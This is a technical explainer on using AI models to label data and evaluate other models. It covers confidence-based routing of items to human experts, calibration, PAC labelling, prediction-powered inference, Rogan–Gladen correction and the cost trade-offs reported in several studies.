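People tend to struggle with the same items as models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), people and models labelled the same 100 items. Five models were wrong on 4% to 10% of the 79 items that people found clear, and on 24% to 48% of the 21 that people were unsure about. A rater's average accuracy therefore overstates how accurate the rater will be on the items that a router sends them.

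### Where confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one along with its label. This uses a few extra tokens. Some models, including most image classifiers, also calculate a probability for every possible label, but providers of commercial language models often hide those probabilities.

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as a measure of its confidence. Twenty samples cost about twenty times as much as one, which can matter if the model has to search the web or reason at length.

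Developers can also compare different models' answers and send a person the items on which the models disagree. This worked well for the e-commerce labels in *SynthAVE*, which had an estimated error rate of 2.4% where the models agreed and 66.8% where they disagreed. At $40 a review, correcting one wrong label would cost about $1,700 where the models agreed and $60 where they disagreed.

Reviewing a model's least confident decisions does not always turn up so many mistakes. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 decisions about clinical trial documents in which a model had the least confidence. They corrected five, so at the same price per review each correction would cost $320. The experts also upheld all 24 randomly chosen decisions they checked, but with so few checks the true error rate could still be as high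 as 12%.

Disagreement between models is a good warning of errors only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models give yes-or-no labels and are each wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of items, and only 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If a shared misunderstanding misleads both on 5% of items and their other mistakes are independent, they disagree on only 9.5% of items, and 5.8% of the labels they agree on are wrong. The developer would see fewer disagreements and could easily take this as a sign that the labels are more reliable.

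*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) relied on agreement to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models read each column of text, and a person settled the fields where they differed. A second pair of models and another person did the same, and a final reviewer compared the results. In a test on one page, two mistakes survived. One was in the surname Taibout, which the directory had split with a hyphen at the end of a line. Claude and Qwen both misread the hyphen as a faded letter and produced "Taitbout". Llama made the same mistake, Grok made a different one, and the person settling the disagreement chose Llama's version.

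In the larger project, each pair of models agreed on 75% to 80% of fields at first, and on over 85% after Yi dropped 150 of the 210 columns, using disagreement between the models as one of the criteria. A check of 60 fields on which the models agreed found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

Disagreement is even harder to use when the label is subjective. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* describes a framework that sends a line of lyrics to a person when three models rate its emotion differently. The study's three human raters also differed widely on ambiguous lines, so a single person's rating may do little to resolve the disagreement.

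### Calibration is not enough

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group items by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

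A calibrated model can still be useless for routing. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which labels are wrong. Conversely, a model that reports 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong may be badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two numbers would identify every mistake.

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of labels and gives each a probability, on 18 labelling tasks with 7,977 items. Jev's median calibration error was 0.157. A small open model had a lower error of 0.128, but its confidence was almost useless for ranking items. Its accuracy, averaged over every possible cut-off from keeping only its most confident labels to keeping them all, was about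 50%, compared with 78% for Jev.

Among 19 language models asked to state their confidence, Claude Opus 5 had a calibration error of only 0.066, while GPT-5.6 Luna's was 0.333. Older research found that models' stated confidence was generally too high, but the best current models are much better calibrated.

Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence because it compares p with a threshold calculated from costs. A developer who can afford some expert labels needs only a good ranking of the items by confidence, because they can use those labels to choose the threshold.

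### PAC labelling, step by step

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) turned this idea into a procedure with a guarantee in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*. The developer chooses a maximum error rate, ε, for the finished batch and an acceptable chance, α, of exceeding it. If both are set to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the batch's error rate will be at most 5%.

A developer might have 10,000 replies to label. The model labels them all and gives each label a confidence score. The developer then draws 500 replies at random and pays experts to label them. The developer uses this sample to decide which of the model's individual labels to keep, though it could also be used to correct the model's average score.

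For any threshold t, let L(t) be the share of the whole batch on which the model's confidence is at least t and its label is wrong. Items below the threshold add nothing to L(t), because experts will label them. The sample gives an estimate of L(t), and a simple upper bound for a sample of m items is

L(t) + 1.645 × √(L(t)(1 − L(t))/m).

The results might look like this:

| Keep the model's label if its confidence is at least | Kept labels in the sample that are wrong | Estimated error in the batch | Upper bound |
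|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 95% | 11 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 17 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 27 | 5.4% | 7.1% |

The developer starts with the most confident labels and lowers the threshold as far as possible while keeping the upper bound at or below 5%. The lowest threshold in the table that qualifies is 90%. If 6,000 replies reach it, experts label the other 4,000. They have also labelled about 300 of the 6,000 as part of the sample, and those labels replace the model's. That makes about 4,300 expert labels, which cost about $172,000 at $40 each, compared with $400,000 for having experts label the whole batch.

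The guarantee holds even though the developer tries many thresholds. As the threshold falls, L(t) can only rise, so the true error first exceeds 5% at a single point. The procedure fails only if the upper bound at that point is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee also holds if the confidence scores are worthless, but the procedure then sends nearly everything to experts and saves little. The simple bound above is only approximate. With it, the error reached 5.2% to 5.9% on three text datasets, so Candès and colleagues used a stricter bound for their main results.

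| Task | Model's error when used alone | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 14% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% |
| Images (ImageNet) | 21.7% | 60% |
| Images (ImageNet v2) | 35.3% | 39% |

GPT-4o, now an old model, labelled text for misinformation and stated its own confidence. An even older image classifier labelled ImageNet pictures. The classifier was wrong more often than GPT-4o, but it saved over three times as many expert labels. Its calculated probabilities probably separated right labels from wrong ones better than GPT-4o's stated confidence did, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

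Fixed thresholds gave much less predictable results. Keeping every label for which GPT-4o reported less than 10% uncertainty left 3.0% of the political bias labels wrong, but 10.1% of the global warming labels.

### Several models with different prices

The procedure can also choose between several cheap sources of labels. Candès and colleagues train a small routing model on fully labelled examples to pick a source for each item. The model is trained to reduce the number of expert labels, so it doesn't necessarily pick the most accurate source. A source that is always right but always has low confidence would save no expert labels, because every item would still go to an expert.

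Training the router replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, because a hard threshold doesn't show whether a slight adjustment would help. The router can then improve in small steps, and the normal procedure sets the final threshold.

On political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. Routing between them saved 42%, far more than the two savings combined. Better routing was not the only cause of the gain, because the training also improved the confidence scores.

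In another version, each source has a price, and the router minimises the total cost of model and expert labels. Candès and colleagues set GPT-4o's price at 25% of an expert's and Claude's at 7.5%. The router saved more than twice as much as GPT-4o alone and more than three times as much as Claude alone. Those model prices are far too high if an expert label costs $40, because even a 50-cent model label would cost only about 1% as much.

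### What the guarantee leaves out

PAC labelling treats the expert's label as the truth. In the political bias test, experts labelled 86% of the articles. If 4% of those labels were wrong, they would add 3.4 percentage points of error, so a batch with a guaranteed error of 5% could have an actual error of about 8%.

The guarantee limits the error rate across the whole batch, so the labels that the model supplies can have a much higher error rate than the target. With the fixed 10% threshold on political bias, the developer kept GPT-4o's labels for 17.8% of the articles. The wrong labels among these made up 3.0% of the batch, which meets the 5% target, but they were about one in six of the labels kept.

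Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limit the error rate among the kept labels instead. Their method keeps a label only if the model is unusually confident compared with its confidence on mistakes that experts have already found. On difficult mathematics problems with a target error rate of 5%, 4.7% of the labels it kept were wrong, compared with 11.3% for another method. The method guarantees the target only on average over many batches, so the error rate in a single batch can exceed it.

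Neither guarantee distinguishes a harmless error from a dangerous one, so a batch can meet its target and still miss every dangerous reply.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had judged every sentence, and their majority vote was the reference label.

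The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. A program discarded the attempts with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the label, and the share of attempts that agreed with it became the confidence score.

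The human raters were crowd workers not selected for skill at fact-checking. Sentences had 5.5 ratings on average, and a single rating was right 75.1% of the time. The researchers kept the model's label when its confidence was above 62% and used the crowd workers' majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

| Protocol | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
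| Crowd workers' majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Routing, unassisted crowd workers | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Routing, crowd workers who saw evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Routing the uncertain sentences to crowd workers produced more correct labels than using the model alone, even though the workers were less accurate than the model overall. But the workers did worse than usual on those sentences. A developer who expected them to label 80.6% of those sentences correctly would have predicted a gain of about 56 correct labels over the model, but the actual gain was about 30.

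Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI help, each with a separate group of raters. Only one significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. It showed the model's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. Single ratings were right 73.3% of the time with this help and 67.3% without it. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped raters when the model was right but misled them when it was wrong.

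The rise from 71.3% to 84.5% in the table probably overstates the value of the evidence. The two figures are majority votes from different rounds, and people from earlier rounds could take part again in the later one, so some of them had already had practice.

In a third round, with more experienced raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Help that included the model's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than no help. Unassisted raters had become much better, with 82.7% of single ratings correct across the full set. Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% with unassisted raters. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain on new sentences might be a little smaller.

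### What the DeepMind protocol would cost

Jain and colleagues do not report the cost of each protocol, but their rating speeds allow an estimate. In the first round, raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour, so rating every sentence took about

1,918 × 5.5 / 25.2 = 419 hours.

In the round with evidence, each sentence had 6.42 ratings, and raters completed 14.8 an hour. The 280 uncertain sentences would therefore take about

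280 × 6.42 / 14.8 = 121 hours.

Routing removes 85% of the sentences but only 71% of the hours. The 121-hour estimate is rough because the researchers measured rating speed on a wider set of 611 sentences, some of which were probably easier. In the third round, raters completed only 13 ratings an hour, and at that speed the estimate would rise to 138 hours.

At $20 an hour, having people rate every sentence costs about $8,400, and having them rate only the uncertain ones costs about $2,400. Routing also requires 50 model attempts at every sentence, almost 96,000 in total, most of them with several web searches. If each attempt costs 1 cent, that adds $959. Routing is cheaper than full human rating as long as an attempt costs less than about 6 cents.

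A developer who already uses the model would pay only the $2,400 for raters. Accuracy would rise from 87.7% to 91.3%, which means about 69 more correct labels at around $35 each. By this estimate, routing is worth adding if a wrong label costs more than $35.

Reducing the remaining errors would be harder. The final labels contain about 168 errors, and roughly 125 of them are on sentences where the model was confident and nobody checked its label. Even if raters labeled every uncertain sentence correctly, those errors would remain.

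### Where to set the threshold

Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, had three inexpensive models classify sentences from company reports as environmental, social, governance or irrelevant. Their system keeps a label if all three models agree and their stated confidence meets a threshold. An expert labels the rest with the models' suggestions on screen. Lowering the threshold always saves the expert time, so the lowest setting can look like the best one.

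They measured accuracy on 6,000 Korean sentences that experts had already labelled, then used the system to build an English dataset and estimated its cost.

| Confidence required | Labels kept (Korean) | Accuracy of kept labels (Korean) | Estimated labelling cost (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label everything | None | n/a | $511 |
| 90% | 41.7% | 94.6% | $237 |
| 70% | 85.9% | 85.7% | $81 |

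Lee and Kim report savings of 54% with the strict setting and 84% with the loose one. If the experts are always right, the strict setting leaves about 2% of labels wrong and the loose one about 12%. On the 18,270 English training sentences, the loose setting would save another $155 but add about 1,840 wrong labels, so it is better value only if each wrong label costs less than about 8 cents.

The savings also depend on which costs the estimate includes. Using the models to label the whole dataset cost about $107, so the $81 figure cannot include all of that cost. Adding it would bring the total to $188 and reduce the saving from 84% to 63%. But Lee and Kim assumed ordinary annotators' wages. If experts cost ten times as much, the loose setting would save 82% even with the models' cost included, and the break-even price of an error would rise to about 84 cents.

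### When confident labels are wrong

A confidence threshold that works on one task can fail on another. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, published in September 2026, labels that Jev gave with at least 90% confidence were right 97.5% of the time for figurative language but only 61.1% of the time for predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic. On the median task, Jev labeled 38% of items with that much confidence and got 81.5% of those right.

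The worst result came from a task about empathy in conversations between people offering each other support. Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 90%, but only 38.3% of those labels were right. Ibrahim and Zaki give the task's base rate as 37.1%, so high confidence was almost no guide to accuracy.

Sending the other items to a stronger model would not have helped much. None of the 19 language models had a macro-F1 score above 32 out of 100 on the empathy task, although an older classifier trained on examples of the task scored 72. The language models may not have learned how the dataset's creators defined each category.

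Routing between models worked well on most tasks. Using Jev's labels when its confidence was at least 80%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's for the remaining items, gave a median accuracy of 67.4% at 56% of the cost of using Gemini alone, which had a median accuracy of 67.8%. But Gemini costs less than a dollar per 1,000 items, so routing saves only about 40 cents per 1,000, while a single expert label costs $40.

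Agreement across samples can be just as misleading. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) asked two small models each question 20 times. On mathematics problems, answers with more agreement were usually more likely to be right. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, agreement was nearly useless as a sign of accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Repeated sampling reveals random mistakes, but a model that has learned a false medical fact can repeat it every time.

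Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking the confidence score against a small set of trusted labels for every new task. PAC labelling does this automatically with its expert sample. On the empathy task, it would have found too many errors among the confident labels and sent nearly all the items to experts.

### When there are not enough experts

Chow's rule assumes that an expert is always available at the same price. If the model sends over more items than the experts can handle, a queue forms, and each new item delays the ones behind it. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of this delay to the expert's price. The threshold becomes

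1 − M/λ,

where M is the expert's fee plus the expected cost of the extra waiting. As the queue grows, M rises and the threshold falls, so the system accepts model labels that it would otherwise have sent to an expert.

In the main simulations, an expert review costs a quarter as much as an error. If items never had to queue, the expert would see every item on which the model is less than 75% likely to be right. With enough expert capacity to review 35% of incoming items, the threshold is at most about 69%, even when the queue is empty. A shortage of experts therefore raises the error rate even if the routing is perfect.

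Accepting the model's labels without review also makes its confidence score harder to check, because only an expert's label shows whether the model was right. If a few early results make the model look too reliable at some level of confidence, the system stops sending those items to experts and may never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough expert labels have come in. On the medical questions, a system that simply trusted the confidence score had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their method. Their simulations assume that experts are always right.

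For a continuing stream of items that may change over time, *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) instead has experts review some items at random, however confident the model is. This limits the long-run error rate among the labels that nobody reviews. The random checks use expert time that could have gone to uncertain items, but without them a developer would not notice if the model began making confident mistakes on a new kind of question.

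## The case for model labels corrected by an expert sample

A developer who only wants an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct, doesn't need every label to be right. If the labelling model accepts 600 wrong answers and rejects 400 right ones, its count of correct answers is only 200 too high, and a random sample of expert labels can measure that gap. Combining the two sets of labels also gives a more precise estimate of the average than using the expert labels alone.

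### The prediction-powered estimator

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Call the labelling model the judge, and count a "correct" label as 1 and a "wrong" label as 0. The estimate is then

average judge label + average of (expert label − judge label) on the sample.

Suppose the judge accepts 82% of 9,600 replies. Experts and the judge both label another 400, drawn at random. The judge accepts 24 replies that the experts reject, and rejects 16 that they accept. The experts' acceptance rate minus the judge's is therefore (16 − 24)/400, or −2 percentage points, so the estimated accuracy is 80%.

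The sample also determines the margin of error. Expert labels alone would give 80% plus or minus 3.9 points. The corrected estimate has a smaller margin, 3.2 points, because the differences between expert and judge labels vary less than the expert labels do. Reaching that margin with expert labels alone would take about 605 of them. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for the method, calls this number the effective sample size. At $40 an expert label and 1 cent a judge label, the developer saves about $8,200 on experts and spends $100 on the judge.

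A tuned version of the estimator gives the judge less weight:

average expert label + g × (judge's average on the other items − judge's average on the sample).

If the judge accepts fewer replies in the sample than elsewhere, the sample is probably harder than usual, so the formula raises the experts' average. Setting g to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In this example the best value is about 0.68, which raises the effective sample from 605 labels to about 714.

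With unlimited judge labels, the tuned version reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the experts' (*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). The squared correlation here is 0.46, so the reduction is at most 46%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises using a judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, at which point the effective sample is about 1.5 times the real one.

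### Splitting the budget

A developer also has to decide how many labels of each kind to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the split that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. In their simplest policy, the judge labels every item and each item has the same chance, p, of going to an expert as well. For yes-or-no labels, let E be the share of items on which the judge disagrees with the expert, and let V be the variance of the expert labels, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a model that is right 80% of the time. The best expert share is

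p = √( (judge's price/expert's price) × E/(V − E) ).

If E is about as large as V or larger, the judge adds too much noise, and the developer should buy only expert labels. The table applies the rule to a model with 80% accuracy and experts who charge $40. It shows total cost as a percentage of what experts alone would cost for the same precision.

| Judge's error rate | Expert share (judge costs 40 cents) | Total cost | Expert share (judge costs 1 cent) | Total cost |
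|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8% | 20% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 6% | 7.7% | 48% | 1.2% | 39% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 73% | 2.0% | 64% |
| 14% | 26.5% | 94% | 4.2% | 89% |
| 16% or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a model judge that costs 1 cent per label and is wrong 10% of the time, a developer could replace 400 expert labels with 253 expert labels and about 12,400 judge labels, lowering the total cost from $16,000 to about $10,250. Improving the judge's accuracy saves more than lowering its price. If the judge costs 40 cents per label, cutting its error rate from 10% to 6% lowers the total from 73% to 48% of the expert-only cost, while cutting its price to 1 cent lowers the total only to 64%.

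Under the second policy of Angelopoulos and colleagues, experts review more of the items that the judge is likely to get wrong. An item's chance of expert review is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected error, up to a threshold above which an expert labels every item. An item with a 5% chance of review counts as 20 items if an expert reviews it, which keeps the average unbiased.

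Suppose the 40-cent judge is wrong on 2.5% of the easy 80% of items and 40% of the hard 20%, so its overall error rate is still 10%. Under the best policy, experts review hard items four times as often as easy ones, and the total cost falls from 73% to 48% of the experts-only cost.

This policy requires knowing in advance where the judge makes mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the first estimates of this may be poor. For example, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* used an automatic scorer's confidence to decide how many human labels to buy for each group of answers. For one question-answering system, the scorer was almost certain about the highest-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. People had accepted only 77% of those answers, and the mean squared error of the final estimate rose by 72%. For another system, the same rule cut the error by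 half.

The same study found a simpler method that works almost as well as correcting the estimate. The developer sorts items into ten bins by the judge's score, has experts label the same share of each bin, and averages the expert labels, weighting each bin by its size. On preference data, sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling with them. Adding the best possible linear correction to the binned sample reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because both methods use the same information in the judge's scores.

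### The square-root rule and the 14-fold saving

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, reached a similar budget rule for judges that give scores instead of yes-or-no labels. They use the expert sample to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected expert scores. The estimate then has two sources of uncertainty, which shrink separately. Scoring more items reduces the first, and buying more expert labels makes the curve more accurate, which reduces the second. If the variance is a/n + b/m for n judge scores and m expert labels, the best ratio is

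m/n = √(judge's price/expert's price) × √(b/a).

If experts become four times as expensive, the best expert share therefore halves. The rule also gives a check on spending, because at the best split the share of the budget that goes to experts equals the share of the variance that comes from the curve.

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on about 5,000 prompts and five AI systems. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, stood in for the human expert. With GPT-5 labels for 5% of the prompts, the method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. The total cost was $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score every answer.

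The best expert share under the paper's own rule was about 17%, not the 5% used. A 17% share would give the same precision for about 25% less money. In a run with 1,000 prompts, about 90% of the variance came from the curve, but only 44% of the budget went to expert labels. The best share also depends on prices, and would be about 1% with a $40 expert, a 1-cent judge and the same variances.

The 14-fold saving is a poor measure of how much the judge helped, because the comparison is with labelling everything. Having GPT-5 score a random 5% of each system's answers, without a judge, would have cost $2.75, a 20-fold saving. That estimate would probably have been less precise, but the published cost comparison doesn't show by how much. The 14-fold saving also depends on using one curve for all five systems; for a single system, the saving was 8.8-fold.

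### When a direct audit is cheaper

A fairer test compares the judge with a direct audit of the same precision, in which experts label a random sample and the developer averages their labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives the condition under which using the judge requires fewer expert labels than the audit does.

Let A be the true accuracy of the model under test. The judge accepts a share s of its right answers (the judge's sensitivity) and a share f of its wrong ones (the false-positive rate). Overall it accepts a share

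q = sA + f(1−A), so A = (q − f)/(s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The experts' job is to measure s and f. If judge labels are so cheap that q is known exactly, and the experts check n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones, the variance of the estimate is

[A² s(1−s)/n₁ + (1−A)² f(1−f)/n₀] / (s−f)².

Splitting B expert labels between right and wrong answers in the best way reduces this to

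[A√(s(1−s)) + (1−A)√(f(1−f))]² / (B(s−f)²).

A direct audit with B labels has a variance of A(1−A)/B. Dividing the audit's variance by the judge's gives

A(1−A)(s−f)² / [A√(s(1−s)) + (1−A)√(f(1−f))]².

The judge saves expert labels only if this ratio is above 1.

If a model is 80% accurate and a judge with 95% sensitivity accepts 30% of its wrong answers, the judge is right about 90% of the time. The ratio is then 0.0676/0.0708, or about 0.96, so calibrating the judge takes slightly more expert labels than ignoring it. If the judge accepts only 10% of wrong answers, its accuracy rises to only 94%, but the ratio rises to about 2.1, so calibrating the judge roughly halves the number of expert labels needed.

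The false-positive rate matters so much because the formula divides by s − f. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate but does little to identify the wrong ones.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested eight models as judges of one another, in 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 pairs had a ratio above 1. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, no pair had a ratio above 1. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but the ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

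The judge must also save enough to cover its inference costs. For the six pairs that passed, it saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. The judge would therefore save money on all six pairs compared with expert labels at $40 each, but on none compared with crowd labels at 5 cents each.

Even these results are slightly too favorable to the judge, because they leave out the cost of finding wrong answers. The best split needs more wrong answers than a random sample contains, and only expert review can identify them. With an ordinary random sample, the ratio for the 90% accurate judge falls from 0.96 to about 0.85.

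### Why the estimators disagree

The prediction-powered example at the start of this section used the same 90% accurate judge, with 95% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate. In that example, adding the judge's labels to 400 expert labels gave an estimate as precise as about 605 expert labels would give alone. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, adding the judge's labels makes the estimate less precise than using the expert labels alone. The table compares the methods, assuming unlimited free judge labels. Each figure is the number of expert labels a direct audit would need divided by the number the method needs.

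| Method | 30% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, best split | 0.96 | 2.10 |
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | 0.85 | 2.06 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 1.61 | 2.68 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 1.85 | 3.06 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the plain prediction-powered estimate has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate if the expert sample is random and the judge is better than chance but imperfect. For yes-or-no labels, no standard method beats the tuned version of the prediction-powered estimate in large samples.

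Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the expert labels only to measure the judge's error rates. In a random sample, the share of answers that experts accept also directly estimates the model's accuracy, but Rogan–Gladen does not use this estimate. The tuned estimator uses both kinds of information, so its figure in the table is exactly one higher than Rogan–Gladen's with the same sample.

A Rogan–Gladen ratio of 1 corresponds to a tuned ratio of 2, so the judges in the other 50 of the 56 pairs could still have saved some expert labels, but no more than half. Even for the best pair, the tuned ratio could not exceed 2.45.

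Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the expert sample isn't representative. Landesberg and Narayan tried expert samples in which 30% or 70% of the labels were positive, although the true share was about 51%. Their own method was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen was off by less than one. This advantage disappears if a developer can draw the sample at random.

### The factor-of-two limit

Model judges save the most expert labels when a strong judge evaluates a weak model, but developers most need evaluations of their newest and strongest models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels by more than half. This limit holds for yes-or-no scores however many judge labels the developer buys, and a slightly weaker version holds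 for judges that give continuous scores.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and the judge is also right 90% of the time. A judge could reach that accuracy by accepting every answer, but it would be worthless. The most useful judge with this accuracy never accepts a wrong answer, so all its mistakes are rejections of right ones. It accepts 80% of the answers, all of them right, and rejects 20%, half of them right.

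The accepted answers are then all correct, and each rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The variance falls from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. In general, a judge as accurate as the model can multiply the value of each expert label by at most twice the model's accuracy, which can approach two but never exceed it.

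Dorner and colleagues also tested real judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. They found savings above twofold only when leading models judged much weaker ones, such as when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B. The limit might not apply to a judge that has something the tested model lacked, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, because the judge could then be more accurate than that model without being more capable.

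Savings are smaller still when the labels record preferences. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges to predict which of two models' answers people had preferred on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. With 41 to 49 human votes per pair of models, the tuned estimator's 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide. The standard formula gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide for the human votes alone, so the judges seem to have added nothing. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also found that tuning helped only marginally when the model's preferences were weakly correlated with people's. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, it would save only about 10% of expert labels.

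Rare mistakes are another difficult case. Suppose one reply in 500 is dangerous, and a judge flags 95% of the dangerous replies and 1% of the safe ones. The judge is right 99% of the time, but the plain estimator would need five times as many expert labels as a direct audit, and the tuned version would need only about 15% fewer than the audit. The developer would do better to have experts check every flagged reply, about 120 in a batch of 10,000, plus a random sample of the rest.

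### Comparing several models

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's mistakes can affect two models unequally and reverse their ranking, which could lead a developer to choose the worse one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 90, although B is better.

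*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also argues that a correction that works for one model may not work for another, so comparing models is riskier than scoring a single model.

The safest solution is to collect a separate expert sample for each system, but that loses the saving from sharing one. As a compromise, Landesberg and Narayan recommend fitting the curve on one system and checking it on 50 to 200 expert labels from each of the others. In their test, the curve worked for three other systems but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

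Checking the calibration on more systems adds an estimated 10% to 20% to the cost at first. With human experts, the checks could cost as much as the calibration or more. At $40 a label, fitting the calibration curve on 250 labels costs $10,000, and checking it on four more systems costs $8,000 to $32,000.

A more precise score for each system doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* found that methods with a lower error on individual systems sometimes picked the wrong system as the best.

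### Why no single label becomes more reliable

In the example at the start of this section, the correction lowers the estimated accuracy from 82% to 80%, but it doesn't change any of the judge's 9,600 unchecked labels. About 960 of those are still wrong, and the calculation doesn't identify which ones. An accepted reply has about a 93% chance of being right on average, but the chance could be 99% for questions about common painkillers and 60% for questions about transplant drugs.

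The correction can also hide such differences. If the judge scores one kind of question ten points too high and another equally common kind ten points too low, the errors cancel and the sample shows no average bias. Landesberg and Narayan warn that a curve can pass their check on average and still be wrong for subgroups or extreme scores. A developer can test each subgroup, but each test needs its own expert labels.

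Expert labels on a sample establish nothing certain about the unchecked replies. Suppose experts accept 320 of 400 replies sampled from a batch of 10,000. The batch's accuracy would be 3.2% if all the unchecked replies were wrong and 99.2% if they were all right. The developer can report 80% with a small margin of error only because the sample was random, which makes these extremes very unlikely. The estimate applies to the batch as a whole and can't show whether a particular unchecked reply is right.

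PAC labelling has the same limitation, because it guarantees only an error rate for the batch. If the developer needs to know whether the reply about the two medicines is safe, someone qualified has to check that reply.

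## Does assistance save rater time?

When a qualified rater checks a reply about two medicines, the developer pays for the time it takes. AI assistance might shorten the check, but the rater also has to read the assistance and decide whether to trust it. Researchers can only tell which effect is larger by timing raters with and without assistance, but they have often counted items instead.

### Why counting items misleads

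Items differ in length and difficulty, so halving the number of items doesn't necessarily halve the work. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, for example, routing removed 85% of the sentences but only about 71% of the hours.

Researchers studying active learning faced this problem long before language models could label text. In active learning, a model chooses which items people label next, usually the ones it is least sure about, so that it learns more from each label. Researchers usually tested these methods on data that people had already labelled and measured the saving in sentences or words, but models tend to be unsure about long, hard sentences.

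*How well does active learning actually work?* (Baldridge and Palmer, 2009) summarizes a 2008 study of real annotation costs by Burr Settles, Mark Craven and Lewis Friedland. They found that the cost of a label varied with both the item and the annotator. Taking cost into account could improve active learning, but predicting an item's cost was still an unsolved problem.

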